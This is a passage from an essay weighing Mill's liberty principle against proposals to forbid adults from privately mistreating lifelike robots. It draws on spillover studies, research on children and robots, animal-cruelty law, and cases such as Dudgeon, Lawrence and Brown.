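In *How Human is AI?*, the study that comes closest to mistreatment, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had Americans with supervisory jobs ask ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to advise on an ethical dilemma. Some participants had to praise ChatGPT and tell it to feel proud, some had to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, some had to express anger, and the rest had to stay neutral. Afterwards they all answered an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a safety test.

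Two raters scored the 151 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each came from. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility and 2.78 for disappointment, compared with 1.21 and 1.61 for emails from people who had praised it. These gaps are sizeable for such a short exercise.

However, Bernays and colleagues don't report comparing either group with the neutral one, so we can't tell whether blaming a chatbot makes people harsher or praising it makes them gentler. They also don't report a carry-over from anger, though shouting at a machine is more like beating a robot than shaming it is. Participants wrote to Jamie soon after practising reproaches on instruction, so they may have just kept the same tone for a few minutes, and writing a cold email is very different from assaulting someone.

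In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) report two much larger experiments. They preregistered both, fixing their plans before collecting data. The 4,171 American adults who took part played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. They played ten rounds with a computer program, which the researchers described as either a bot or a human, and then ten rounds with a real person.

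People who thought they had been playing with a bot cooperated less with the real person afterwards. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the other group in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second. If the other group had cooperated half the time, they would have cooperated about 32% and 43% of the time. The second result is more trustworthy because, in the first experiment, people who had met a bot were also more likely to suspect that their human partner wasn't real. The second experiment paired people differently and didn't have this problem.

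In the second experiment, people also reported less empathy for a partner when they knew it was a bot, and this partly accounted for their later behaviour towards a human. This gives some support to Kant's idea that feelings carry over. But empathy dropped whether the bot was generous or selfish, and Harrell and Traeger found the drop even after allowing for how the participants themselves had played. If this finding is a reason to restrict the mistreatment of robots, it is also a reason to restrict harmless uses, such as playing cards with them.

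Evidence on voice assistants points the other way. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) examined whether people who bark orders at Siri or Alexa become ruder to each other. They had expected to find an effect, according to BYU Marriott, the business school where Gaskin worked, but found little reason to worry about adults. They attribute this to adults not seeing the assistants as enough of a person. The study leaves open whether the same is true of a humanoid that pleads.

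Humanlike machines may also affect people who treat them well. The London School of Economics reports, in *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, that participants who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their employees. In another experiment from the same research, described in PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour, and the researchers examined their willingness to mistreat human workers. The research suggests that when machines seem to have feelings, people start to see humans as slightly more like machines. Another study found the reverse for robots with extreme, unhumanlike abilities.

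If this is right, kindness to robots isn't obviously the remedy. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long worried that treating robots like people dehumanises people and diverts care from them. A law protecting robots from cruelty might encourage the comparison between robots and people that lowers people's regard for each other.

### Violent video games

Because there is so little research on robots, both sides cite research on video games, in which people have been beating and shooting lifelike figures for decades. Like someone who mistreats a robot, a player knows that nobody is in pain.

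The American Psychological Association reviewed research on violent games for a resolution in 2020. Flattery quotes it as linking these games to more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and to less empathy and helpfulness. Other studies have found no link. Aggression in this sense can be much milder than violence, and no study has conclusively shown that games lead to real violence.

Flattery thinks the link between violent games and aggression makes a link with violence somewhat more likely. He also points out that a decisive experiment would be unethical, since no review board would let researchers give people violent games for months to see whether they assault anyone. This is a fair point, and it partly explains the lack of proof, but someone who wants to restrict other people still needs to find evidence.

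Sparrow describes two camps that have stopped listening to each other. Many social psychologists and some feminists think it is obvious that violent or sexist media make people more violent or sexist. Many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence for this, and stress that nobody has shown an effect on national rates of violent or sexual crime. Sparrow concludes that an argument about cruel habits will persuade hardly anyone who doesn't already believe it. His conclusion is a reason to look for a better argument, but it doesn't show which camp is right.

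If a small group of players became slightly more violent, the effect could easily be too small to detect in national crime rates, which rise and fall for many other reasons.

Sweeney uses video games to warn against mistaking correlation for causation. After several American school shootings at the end of the twentieth century, newspapers and magazines published almost 200 articles linking the attacks to shooting games. Many of the killers had also been lonely at school and depressed, but journalists paid much less attention to that. She adds that adolescents who play video games, including violent ones, tend to have better mental health and closer families. This is also a correlation. Perhaps happy teenagers with settled homes have more time and friends to play with, so it is no better evidence that games are good for people than the shootings are that games are dangerous.

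Robots might have a stronger effect than games because they are physically present. Kicking a humanoid is a lot like kicking a human, whereas pressing a button on a controller doesn't teach anyone to fire a gun. Sweeney accepts this up to a point, but answers that a robot has no warm skin, sweat or blood, so fighting one is more like fighting a standard lamp. Designers might change this, she says, but they couldn't remove the emotional barrier to hurting someone who really feels it. She may be right about the barrier, but Kant's followers are asking whether it survives repeated practice, and she has no more evidence about that than they do.

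### Cruelty to animals

Flattery prefers the comparison with animals. Like a robot, an animal is physically present, and it cries out and cowers. He cites a 2014 review by Eleonora Gullone as significant support for a link between violence toward animals and violence toward people.

Cruelty to animals and violence against people may be linked because the cruelty makes people violent. Alternatively, some people may already be callous or lack empathy, and therefore hurt both animals and humans. Researchers call this a selection effect, because violent people select themselves into the group that hurts animals. Sweeney makes this objection to Darling. Reporting laws may be sensible even if cruelty to animals doesn't cause violence against people, because an injured dog can be good evidence that a child in the same house is in danger.

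Flattery concedes that nobody has established which way the causation runs, and that a lack of empathy probably explains some cases, though he doubts it explains all of them. Even where it does, he says, hurting animals probably makes the lack of empathy worse, and hurting robots could do the same. That is possible, but it's another causal claim that needs its own evidence.

Even if abusing animals makes people more likely to harm others, abusing robots might not. Someone who tortures a cat knows that it is suffering and carries on. If this hardens him, it may be because he has learned to disregard real pain, which someone who mistreats a robot never has to do.

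Some evidence suggests that selection would matter with robots too. A 2015 study, which one of its researchers describes in Science Focus, examined how people's empathic concern related to how they were willing to treat a robot. Research of this kind can show what sort of person mistreats robots, but not how doing so affects that person.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people own humanoid robots, and in an ordinary year 2% of them assault somebody. That makes 2,000 assaults if each attacker does it once. If all the owners started beating their robots, and this raised their risk of assaulting somebody by 5% in relative terms, the yearly rate would rise from 2% to 2.1%, and there would be 2,100 assaults.

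A hundred extra assaults would be a serious matter for the victims, but the increase would be very hard to detect. If a researcher compared these owners with another 100,000 who did not mistreat their robots, chance alone would produce a gap of 100 or more assaults, in either direction, about one time in nine. To have a good chance of detecting the effect, the researcher would need over 300,000 people in each group.

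In another version of the example, beating robots has no effect on assaults. Of the 100,000 owners, 10,000 are violent by temperament, and 11% of them assault somebody each year, compared with 1% of the other 90,000. The total is still 2,000 assaults a year. Half of the violent owners, 5,000 people, enjoy beating their robots, and so do 5,000 of the others.

Among the 10,000 people who beat robots there will be 600 assaults, a rate of 6%. Among the 90,000 who don't there will be 1,400, a rate of about 1.6%. People who beat robots are therefore nearly four times as likely to attack someone, but a ban that everybody obeyed would not prevent any assaults, because beating robots doesn't cause them in this example.

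Beating robots can therefore be strongly correlated with violence toward people without causing it, or cause it while showing almost no correlation. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how violent people were before they began beating robots, or randomly assign who gets the opportunity.

### Letting off steam

Some people think that beating a robot makes people less dangerous because it releases their anger. Sweeney thinks it "not inconceivable" that robots could serve as a safe outlet or help people understand their own aggression, but she doesn't claim to have shown it.

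The research above gives little support to this idea. If venting worked, people who had blamed ChatGPT should have been less hostile to Jamie, but they wrote harsher emails than those who had praised it. This isn't a fair test, since they were following instructions and may not have been angry already. The American Psychological Association's review also found more aggression among people who play violent games, when an outlet should reduce it. Someone may feel calmer after smashing a robot and still be just as likely to hit a person the following week.

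Still, the possibility that beating robots reduces violence matters to anyone who wants a ban as a precaution. If it cut assaults by 5% in the invented example, a ban would lead to a hundred more assaults. With weak evidence, we can't tell whether the mistake is to ban the beatings or to allow them.

Sparrow notes that defenders of venting, like roboticists who want robots to educate, are claiming that what people do with robots changes what they do elsewhere. Some roboticists also argue that a robot's physical body gives it more power over behaviour than other media have. People who make these claims can't easily deny that robots could also corrupt someone. Sparrow adds that companies spend a great deal on advertising because pleasant fantasies influence what people buy, so it would be surprising if representations never affected behaviour.

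A roboticist can answer Sparrow that a robot may be good at teaching French verbs without influencing anyone's temper, just as a textbook can. This answer is much weaker for someone who sells robots as a way to learn kindness or social skills, because if practising gentleness with a machine makes people gentler, it's hard to see why practising cruelty should do nothing. But Sparrow's point is about consistency, and it would be just as consistent to conclude that robots teach less than their makers say.

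### Changing the robot instead of the owner

Flattery defends the Kantian argument against most of its critics, but he worries about using it to justify rights for robots. Such rights would be meant to protect humans from a danger that exists only because companies make robots that seem to feel. If abusing these robots makes people less decent, the obvious precaution is to make fewer of them.

He therefore proposes a principle for designers, "Minimize Sentient Appearance". Other things being equal, a robot that people interact with should seem as little like a feeling creature as possible. Making it obvious that the robot is a machine, for instance with a transparent panel that shows its circuits, isn't enough, because he thinks people react to its cries even when they know what it is. He allows exceptions where there is a strong moral reason for a lifelike robot, such as health care that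 wouldn't work without one.

A rule for manufacturers has a clear advantage for a liberal, because it can work without anybody finding out what happens in a private home. It would still deprive many gentle owners of a robot they would have enjoyed, and it relies on the same unproven premise as a ban. But if somebody is going to act on doubtful evidence, it's better to stop manufacturers from programming robots to whimper than to send the police into people's homes.

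Flattery also considers the objection that the argument would justify banning far too much. A third drink probably makes some people more likely to treat others badly, and a stressful job such as policing may do the same. He replies that the argument covers only the most lifelike robots, and that it is always difficult to decide how much of morality to put into law. His reply limits which robots the law would protect, but it doesn't explain why the state should stop people from beating a humanoid robot while allowing them to get drunk.

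### How much evidence would be enough?

Susan Leigh Anderson, another defender of the Kantian argument, wants people to treat robots respectfully "if there is any chance" that doing otherwise would affect how they treat humans. This advice is easy to follow, since few people lose anything by not beating a robot. But it would be unworkable as a legal standard, because almost anything people enjoy has some chance of making a few of them treat others worse.

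Mill required a definite risk of damage. Establishing that risk for robots should take at least one good study, and preferably several, in which adults repeatedly mistreat lifelike robots by choice. The researchers should measure participants' aggression beforehand and track how they later treat people, using police records or reports from their partners. Evidence of minor rudeness, such as a gruff email, isn't enough. Because researchers in this field have long been divided, they should publish their plans in advance, and sceptics should be able to repeat the result.

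Researchers should also compare beating a robot with what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who would have spent the evening drinking might be less likely to harm others if he beats a robot instead.

The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. In the invented example, a 5% increase means one extra assault a year for every thousand owners, and preventing it would mean restricting all thousand. A liberal who wouldn't ban drinking at home should support a ban on mistreating robots only if the mistreatment increases violence at least as much as drinking does. They should also ask whether a narrower measure would be enough, such as a court order against one violent man or a rule about robot design.

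It is reasonable to ask for studies, because researchers can gather evidence without an experiment that ethics committees would never approve, such as ordering people to beat a robot for a year. If a company released a lifelike model in some regions before others, researchers could compare how assaults by its buyers changed with what happened among similar people elsewhere. They would probably miss a 5% increase, but a 50% increase among the 100,000 owners would mean 1,000 extra assaults, which would be difficult to miss. Researchers therefore have the best chance of finding effects large enough to justify a ban, and so far nobody has found one.

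## What does it show that children's liberty is restricted?

Most parents would stop a six-year-old from torturing a robot dog, even if he owned it and nobody else was in the room. They would also stop him from watching a very violent film. They do this partly for safety and partly because they care what sort of person he becomes. A critic of the liberty argument can conclude that liberty already gives way to these concerns, and can ask why it should not also do so for a man of forty, who is much stronger and may have a worse temper.

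Mill anticipated this challenge. In *On Liberty*, he imagines someone asking why society, which admittedly owes children protection against themselves, doesn't owe the same protection to adults who are "equally incapable of self-government".

The comparison doesn't directly contradict the liberty argument, whose first premise is only about adults. Mill limited his principle to human beings "in the maturity of their faculties" and excluded anyone below the legal age of adulthood. The critic therefore has to show that the reasons for restricting children also apply to adults. Violent films are an awkward example, because a society that sets an age limit for a film has also decided that everyone above that age may watch it.

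### Why adults may restrict children

Young children often don't understand what they are doing or what might come of it. An example in *On Liberty* shows why this matters. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anybody may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he only might fall, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

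A man beating his robot in a fury might be too excited to think properly. That could justify a friend in holding his arm until he calms down, but not in stopping him the following week if he has thought about it and still wants to beat it.

A child's character is also still forming. In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education*, a guide for parents from the 1690s, John Locke discusses children who torment "young birds, butterflies" and other poor creatures they get hold of (quoted in Education Week, 2015). He wanted parents to stop children taking pleasure in this as early as possible, because he thought it would lead to cruelty towards people later. According to the study guide SparkNotes, he was certain that the desire to kill or torment is unnatural and learned. If so, parents can teach children the opposite, and Locke wanted them to do it without whipping.

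Parents also have an authority over their children that nobody has over another adult. They know the child well, and they can drop a rule that turns out to be silly. They make many decisions that the child isn't yet able to make. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) gives the example of parents deciding about the personal information a robot collects, because children can't give informed consent.

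Children also grow out of these restrictions. A boy whose parents forbid him to kick the robot dog can expect to make his own rules in a dozen years, and they forbid it partly to prepare him for that.

### What children do to robots

Locke's worry about children has some basis in how they treat robots. Dražen Brščić and his colleagues sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, on patrol in an Osaka shopping complex. When somebody stood in its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children blocked its path on purpose, particularly when they were in groups without an adult, and that some went on to treat it worse. This fits Locke's view that schoolboys teach one another to misbehave, for example by robbing an orchard.

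In a related study, researchers spent 13 days watching a robot in a shopping mall, where some children insulted, kicked and punched it. They obtained 23 usable interviews with five- to nine-year-olds who had seriously abused it. Most of these children considered the robot humanlike, and had abused it out of curiosity about its reactions or for enjoyment. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing.

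The researchers chose these children because they had abused the robot, so the interviews can't show whether seeing a robot as humanlike makes abuse more likely. The interviews also don't show how the children later treated their classmates. But they do suggest an important difference between children and the man in the base case, who knows that he is hitting a machine. A child who thinks the robot notices the kicks, and keeps kicking, is a bit like Locke's child with the bird.

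Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied children's views of an adult mistreating a robot. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about fifteen minutes each with Robovie, a robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie talked about coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Then an experimenter interrupted its turn in the game and told it to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, its feelings were hurt and it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

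In the interviews that followed, 54% of the children thought the experimenter had been wrong to shut the robot in the closet, while 98% would have objected if it had been a person and none objected to putting a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. To count as moral reasoning, a child's objection had to rest on fairness or welfare, and the child had to apply it even to a country where people put robots in closets all the time. Only 31% passed this test for the robot, compared with 74% for a person.

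Only 14% of the children denied that a person can own Robovie. Since 54% objected to putting it in the closet, at least 40% must have objected without denying that the robot could be somebody's property. For these children, owning the robot didn't give someone the right to treat it however they liked.

However, the children's judgements depended partly on a deception. Robovie seemed much more capable than it was, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that somebody at a computer was controlling it. Putting a robot in a closet is also much milder than hitting it with a baseball bat, though 79% objected when Kahn and colleagues asked about aliens who crush Robovie for recycling.

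Older children were less protective. Among the 12-year-olds, 70% objected to the closet, but only 37% of the 15-year-olds did. The study measured different children at each age, so we can't tell whether individuals change their minds as they grow up. One reason for stopping a small child from mistreating a robot is that he may think he is really hurting somebody. If children do change their minds, that reason becomes weaker with age.

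Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, noted that companies had begun to market some humanoid robots to families with children. Voice assistants came into many homes soon afterwards. According to Science Focus, some parents feared that these speakers were teaching their children to be rude, and Amazon and Google responded with optional features that encourage children to say please and thank you. The companies' response to this worry isn't evidence that rudeness to a speaker carries over to people.

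We can't assume that Burton and Gaskin's reassuring result for adults holds for children. If adults stay polite to each other because they don't see an assistant as enough of a person, rudeness could carry over more easily in children. In Kahn's study, 60% of the children thought Robovie had feelings. If researchers found a strong effect in children, we couldn't assume the same for adults either.

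Designers have tried to change how children behave. South Korean researchers built Shelly, a robotic tortoise that lights up and dances when a child strokes it, and withdraws into its shell for a while when a child hits it too hard. An early evaluation found that this reduced abuse while keeping the children interested, if Shelly stayed in its shell for a suitable length of time. American Scientist suggests that such robots could contribute to moral development. They might, but a child who has learned that hitting Shelly makes it stop playing hasn't necessarily learned anything about hitting people.

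Parents may also worry that a child is too attached to a robot. *Robot Abuse and Robot Addiction* (Nomura, 2023) discusses both children who abuse robots and children who become addicted to communicating with them. A sensible parent might limit a girl's time with a robot she adores, even if she never mistreats it. Hardly anybody would conclude from this that the state may limit how long an adult talks to a robot.

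Caution with children makes sense while the evidence is this thin. Science Focus recommends keeping robot abuse away from "impressionable children" at least until there is more research, and a child loses very little if his parents follow that advice. For adults, the same caution would require a law that somebody would have to enforce in their homes.

### Which reasons apply to a grown man?

An ordinary adult can weigh a risk once he knows about it. He has no guardian, and a general ban would last for the rest of his life. The concern about character applies better to adults, because their characters can change too. A kind man can become callous after years in a brutal job, and a violent man can learn to control himself.

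Concern for character doesn't entitle just anyone to interfere, even with a child. Suppose the boy next door kicks his robot dog in his bedroom. A neighbour who thinks this is bad for him may speak to his parents, but she may not walk in and take the toy away, even though his character is still forming. If his parents decide the kicking is harmless, she may think they're foolish, but few people would want her to call the police. Parents may interfere because they have authority over the boy as well as a reason to worry about him, and nobody has that authority over a grown man.

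Almost everything in adults' lives shapes their character a little, including their work, their friends and what they read. Parents may supervise all of this for a small child. A government that supervised adults in the same way would have a say in nearly everything they do, even if it began by restricting something as unattractive as beating robots.

Locke did apply his view to adults in one respect. He remarked that English practice kept butchers off juries in trials for life and death, and took this as recognition that killing animals hardens people. If he was right, the practice kept butchers from one task in which hardness might lead to somebody's death, but left them free to keep working as butchers. Likewise, a care home could refuse to hire a man who boasts about torturing his robot, even if nobody had the right to stop him from doing it at home.

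Parents' aims give the critic a better argument. Parents keep wine from a child because it is bad for children, and they don't mind if he drinks it later. But when they teach him not to be cruel, they hope the lesson will last. It would be odd to teach a boy for years not to torment things that cry out, then tell him at eighteen that it had never mattered. If parents stop him for the sake of his character, they presumably believe that a good man wouldn't torment them either.

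This is a fair point about morality, but it doesn't justify compulsion. Parents also make children share their toys, tell the truth and thank people for gifts, and they hope these lessons will last too. Friends may think less of an adult who is stingy or never thanks anyone, but the law doesn't require him to change.

### Mill's reply about upbringing

Mill answered his imaginary critic that society has already had "absolute power" over people throughout their childhood, when it could try to make them capable of rational conduct. If it lets a considerable number of them grow up as "mere children", he said, it has itself to blame. He didn't expect perfection, but he thought each generation could make the next one as good as itself, and a little better.

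Mill also thought that society has plenty of influence over adults without using force. Accepted opinion carries authority, and people who behave badly have to live with other people's dislike. He warned that force tends to make independent people rebel and treat defiance as a sign of spirit. His example was the coarse behaviour that became fashionable under Charles II, after the Puritans had tried to impose their morals on everybody. A ban on beating robots could conceivably give it the same appeal, though one episode from the seventeenth century is weak evidence for that.

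Society's failure to educate a man as a child is a weak reason for leaving him alone as an adult. If his parents and teachers didn't teach him to control his temper, that isn't his girlfriend's fault, and she may still need protection from him. Mill can accept this, since he allowed society to step in when someone else is at definite risk. Mill's reply works best when the only complaint is that the man's character is poor.

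A harder objection to answer is that most of today's adults grew up without lifelike robots. Nobody taught the man at the age of six how to treat a machine that pleads with him, so it's not obvious that society has had its chance to teach him. Mill's defender can say that people did teach him about cruelty, and that he can think about how the lesson applies to a new machine. If every invention entitled society to resume the upbringing of its adults, their liberty would never be secure.

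Mill's use of the comparison with children should make the critic cautious. He excluded "backward states of society" from his principle because he thought they were in their childhood, and he allowed a ruler who wanted to improve them to use any means that would work if nothing else would. Few people would defend this today. People who are confident that they can improve others easily come to think of them as children, and they could easily think of a robot's owner this way.

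### Seat belts and drugs

The critic could instead point to laws that restrict competent adults for their own good. Many countries require drivers to wear seat belts and forbid people to use certain drugs, even at home. If the state may protect adults from crash injuries or heroin, perhaps it may also protect them from becoming cruel.

A seat belt protects a driver from an injury he wants to avoid, just as the man on Mill's bridge doesn't want to fall into the river. The driver can still go wherever he likes, and the police can check his belt without entering his house. A ban on beating robots would take away the whole activity, and the police could hardly enforce it without looking into people's homes. It would also protect a man who beats robots from becoming hard-hearted, which he may not consider an injury. If he likes being that way, the state would have to claim to know better than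 he does what is good for him.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a reason to think he is mistaken. Science Focus quotes her as saying that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because this doesn't develop any of the traits, skills or motivations that make up human excellence. She may be right, but one could make the same complaint about people who spend most of their free time watching bad television. She recommends encouraging activities that bring out good character, and Mill would not have objected to that.

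Drug laws are a closer parallel, because they apply inside the home. But besides pointing to what drugs do to a user's character, their supporters argue that addiction takes away a user's ability to decide whether to stop, and that addicts may steal or neglect their children. Someone who wants a similar law for robots would need evidence that beating them is addictive or endangers other people. Nomura's "robot addiction" refers to communicating with robots, not beating them, and the evidence on violence is too weak to show a definite danger.

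The drug laws may also be unjustified. Mill thought this of the alcohol prohibition laws that nearly half the American states had passed, and someone who agrees with him won't accept one restriction as an argument for another. Even someone who supports seat belt laws and drug laws can require that an injury be serious and well established before the state protects an adult from himself. Nobody has shown that beating a robot causes such an injury to the person who beats it.

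### A parent who beats a robot in front of a child

Suppose the man beats the robot in the kitchen while his seven-year-old daughter is having breakfast. Other people now have a much better reason to object. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* reports Darling's argument that the way adults treat robots could teach their children what is acceptable. Albert Bandura's experiments in the early 1960s make this plausible, since nursery-school children who watched an adult attack an inflatable doll often attacked it in the same way. But the children were copying what the adult did to a doll, so the experiments don't show how they would treat another child.

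The children in Kahn's study also watched an adult ignore a robot's pleas. Only 1% spoke up briefly at the time and 3% at more length, though 58% looked at the experimenter who had been with them from the start. Yet more than half said afterwards that what the adult did was wrong. The daughter may likewise mind very much even if she says nothing at breakfast.

She may also think her father is doing something much worse than he thinks he is. In Kahn's study, 77% of the children believed Robovie could be their friend. If the girl believes this of the robot in the kitchen, she sees her father hurting a friend who begs him to stop, and she may wonder whether he will hurt her next. It might not help to tell her it is only a machine. The experimenter told Robovie in front of the children that it was "just a robot", and most of them still objected to putting it in the closet.

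Mill's principle covers this case without any claim about robots. Mill thought that a man whose habits cause his family grief deserves reproach for being unkind to them, even if the habits are innocent in themselves. The father would do his daughter a similar wrong if he made her sit through a horror film, though there is nothing wrong with his watching it alone.

Mill is less convincing about bad examples. He thought that when somebody harms only himself, his example usually discourages others, because they also see the harm it does him. But the girl sees her father beat the robot and then sit down to his coffee, apparently unharmed. If she thinks the robot can suffer, she sees him wrong somebody else and get away with it, which Mill considered an especially harmful kind of example.

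If a father mistreats a robot in front of his daughter, whether the law should step in depends on how badly she is affected. Parents do many things in front of their children that they shouldn't, such as screaming at each other, and the state normally waits until a child is at risk of serious harm. One outburst would hardly justify taking him to court. If he did it every night and she was terrified, officials might have to act, but they wouldn't need a special law about robots, because they would have the same reason to act if he terrified her by smashing plates.

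He could also harm her without her seeing anything. Children can become strongly attached to a robot, and American Scientist notes that a child may be upset if it breaks down or needs replacing. If the robot has kept the girl company for years and her father destroys it while she is at school, she loses something she loved, even if he paid for it and nobody was watching.

Suppose a father wants to smash a robot at home. If his young daughter has never cared about the robot and is away for the weekend, his duty to her gives him no reason to spare it, though it does give him a reason to clear away the pieces before she gets back.

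## Which private acts do liberal societies forbid, and does mistreating a robot belong with them?

A man who savagely beats his son commits a crime, even in his own home with the curtains drawn. Defenders of the liberty argument don't deny this. Their critics reply that a society that sends police into a family home has already given up the idea that what people do in private is nobody else's business.

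In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill complained that people defended a father's control over his children as if the children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". He thought a man should be free in his own concerns, but that a child's life is not one of them, so the state has to watch how a father uses the power it allows him.

Mill wanted the state to make parents educate their children, to test every child once a year, and to fine a father whose child had not learned to read, making him work off the fine if necessary. But he would not have let the state stop an adult from getting drunk.

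Even so, the law has sometimes allowed parents to hit their children. In *R v Brown* (1993), a House of Lords case about sadomasochism, judges listed situations in which one person may lawfully hurt another, including surgery, sport and a parent's reasonable chastisement of a child. Scotland and Wales have since abolished the chastisement defence. People argued about how much a parent may hurt a child, but privacy was never the justification.

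### From children to animals

Mill made the same argument for animals in his treatise on political economy. Opponents of laws against cruelty to animals had said that such laws meddled in domestic life. Mill called this "the grossest misunderstanding of the principles of liberty". He thought the homes of "domestic tyrants" were among the places where the law most needed to interfere.

Children can't look after their own interests, and the adults who should do it for them sometimes hurt them instead. Animals are in much the same position. Mill objected to the factory laws of his day for classing grown women with children, because women are as capable as men of managing their own affairs. Women needed the law to stop giving their property to their husbands.

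An owner's power over a thing calls for supervision only if life can go well or badly for that thing. A robot is at least as much in its owner's power as a dog is, but that alone doesn't justify supervising the owner, since the same is true of a toaster and nobody thinks toaster owners need supervision.

Mill also offered a test. If a sufficiently strong person would have a duty to stop an act by force when someone attempted it in front of him, then society has a duty to repress it. Suppose a strong man looks through a window and sees someone whipping a dog. He ought to go in and take the whip away. If he knows the dog is a machine that feels nothing, he has no such duty and would be wrong to break in and grab the owner's arm, though he can still think the owner disgusting.

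Mill thought the cruelty to the animals was reason enough for animal-cruelty laws, and he regretted that many supporters justified them instead by the effect of savage habits on humans. Of these two reasons, only the effect on humans applies to a robot that cannot feel.

Modern law mostly follows Mill. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if the person knew or should have known that he would. Owners are not exempt, even at home. The Act covers vertebrates, and ministers may extend it to other creatures only if scientific evidence satisfies them that those creatures can feel pain or suffer.

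The same Act lets an owner have his dog killed if the vet does it humanely. So even if the law gave robots the protection that dogs have, the man in the base case could probably still switch his robot off and scrap it, as long as he stopped hurting it first.

### What consenting adults may do

Other laws leave private conduct alone even when most people strongly disapprove of it. Sex between men was once a crime in Northern Ireland, even in private. The Council of Europe's *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* describes how police raided Jeffrey Dudgeon's house, took his letters and diaries, and questioned him about his sexual life for four and a half hours. He got his papers back a year later with annotations all over them.

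In *Case of Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights found by fifteen votes to four that Northern Ireland's law against sex between men violated Jeffrey Dudgeon's right to respect for his private life. The judges accepted that many people in Northern Ireland sincerely believed changing the law would damage the moral fabric of society. But the authorities had for some years not enforced the law against consenting men over 21, and nobody had produced evidence that moral standards had suffered. The court held that shock or offence at what others do in private cannot on its own justify punishment when only consenting adults are involved. Northern Ireland changed its law the following year.

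Judge Zekia, who dissented, found it odd to give so much weight to one man's private life and so little to the morals of the majority. He also predicted disturbances if the law changed. Mill's warning about letting majorities judge private conduct applies to this argument.

In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. Justice Kennedy wrote at the start of his opinion that "the State is not omnipresent in the home", but he added that liberty is more than a matter of place. According to FindLaw's summary, the court adopted an earlier dissent by Justice Stevens, who had held that a majority's traditional view of a practice as immoral isn't a sufficient reason to prohibit it. The summary also lists what the case did not involve, including minors, people who might be injured or coerced, people who might not easily refuse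 consent, and public conduct.

The man in the base case seems to pass these tests too. He is an adult, nobody else sees him, and no person gets hurt. The robot may plead with him to stop, but consent matters because a person has a will that others should respect, and an unfeeling machine playing a recording has no such will.

The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Brown*. In 1987, police investigating another matter found videotapes of a group of men who had, for ten years, been beating, branding and wounding one another for sexual pleasure. Everybody had supposedly agreed, a code word could stop the violence, and nobody had needed a doctor or complained to the police. After the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, the men pleaded guilty to assault. The Lords upheld their convictions by three votes to two.

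Three of the men took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them unanimously in *Laskey and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1997). The court distinguished their case from Dudgeon's because their activities had involved a significant degree of injury. It held that a state may use the criminal law to regulate the infliction of physical harm, whether during sex or otherwise.

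The four kinds of act compare as follows.

| Private act | Who gets hurt | Usual legal answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating one's child savagely | The child, who can't protect himself | Forbidden | To protect the child |
| Tormenting one's own animal | The animal | Forbidden | To protect it from suffering |
| Injuring a willing adult (*Brown*, *Laskey*) | The willing adult | Forbidden in England if the injury is more than trifling | Physical danger, though some judges also condemned the cruelty |
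| Sex between consenting adults (*Dudgeon*, *Lawrence*) | Nobody | Allowed | Other people's disapproval isn't enough |

The critic is right that these laws show an act isn't allowed just because it is done in private. But three of the four rows involve somebody with a body that can be hurt, and in the row that doesn't, the conduct is legal. A robot belongs with children and animals only if it can be a victim. Otherwise the critic has to find a law that forbids private conduct without protecting a victim, and *Brown* looks like the best candidate.

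### Does *Brown* reach a man and his robot?

Lord Templeman, one of the three judges in the majority, seems at first to support the critic who thinks the robot's owner enjoys cruelty. He distinguished violence that is incidental to some activity from violence "inflicted for the indulgence of cruelty". He also said that society may protect itself against "a cult of violence" and that pleasure in inflicting pain is evil.

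But Templeman accepted that the consent of the person struck is a defence when no actual bodily harm results. A sadist who humiliated a willing partner without injuring him would therefore not have been guilty of assault, however much he enjoyed the cruelty. Guilt in such cases depended on an injury, which English courts required to be more than "merely transient and trifling", and a robot can't suffer such an injury.

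Lord Mustill, who dissented, noted that the men had not been prosecuted for other things they had done, most of them more disgusting than the acts before the court. He inferred that the authorities could find no statute to cover them. The acts charged as assault had broken the skin or caused more than trifling hurt. If disgust or cruelty alone had been enough for a conviction, prosecutors would probably have started with the worst conduct.

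The majority also relied on the danger of the acts. Lord Jauncey thought that only good luck had prevented serious injury, since wounds can become septic and blood can carry HIV. He added that other people might do the same things less carefully. Lord Templeman doubted that all the consents were genuine, because some of those hurt were young and the men had used drink and drugs. A man who beats his robot may cut his knuckles, but he doesn't infect the robot, and the concern about drink and drugs doesn't apply to it.

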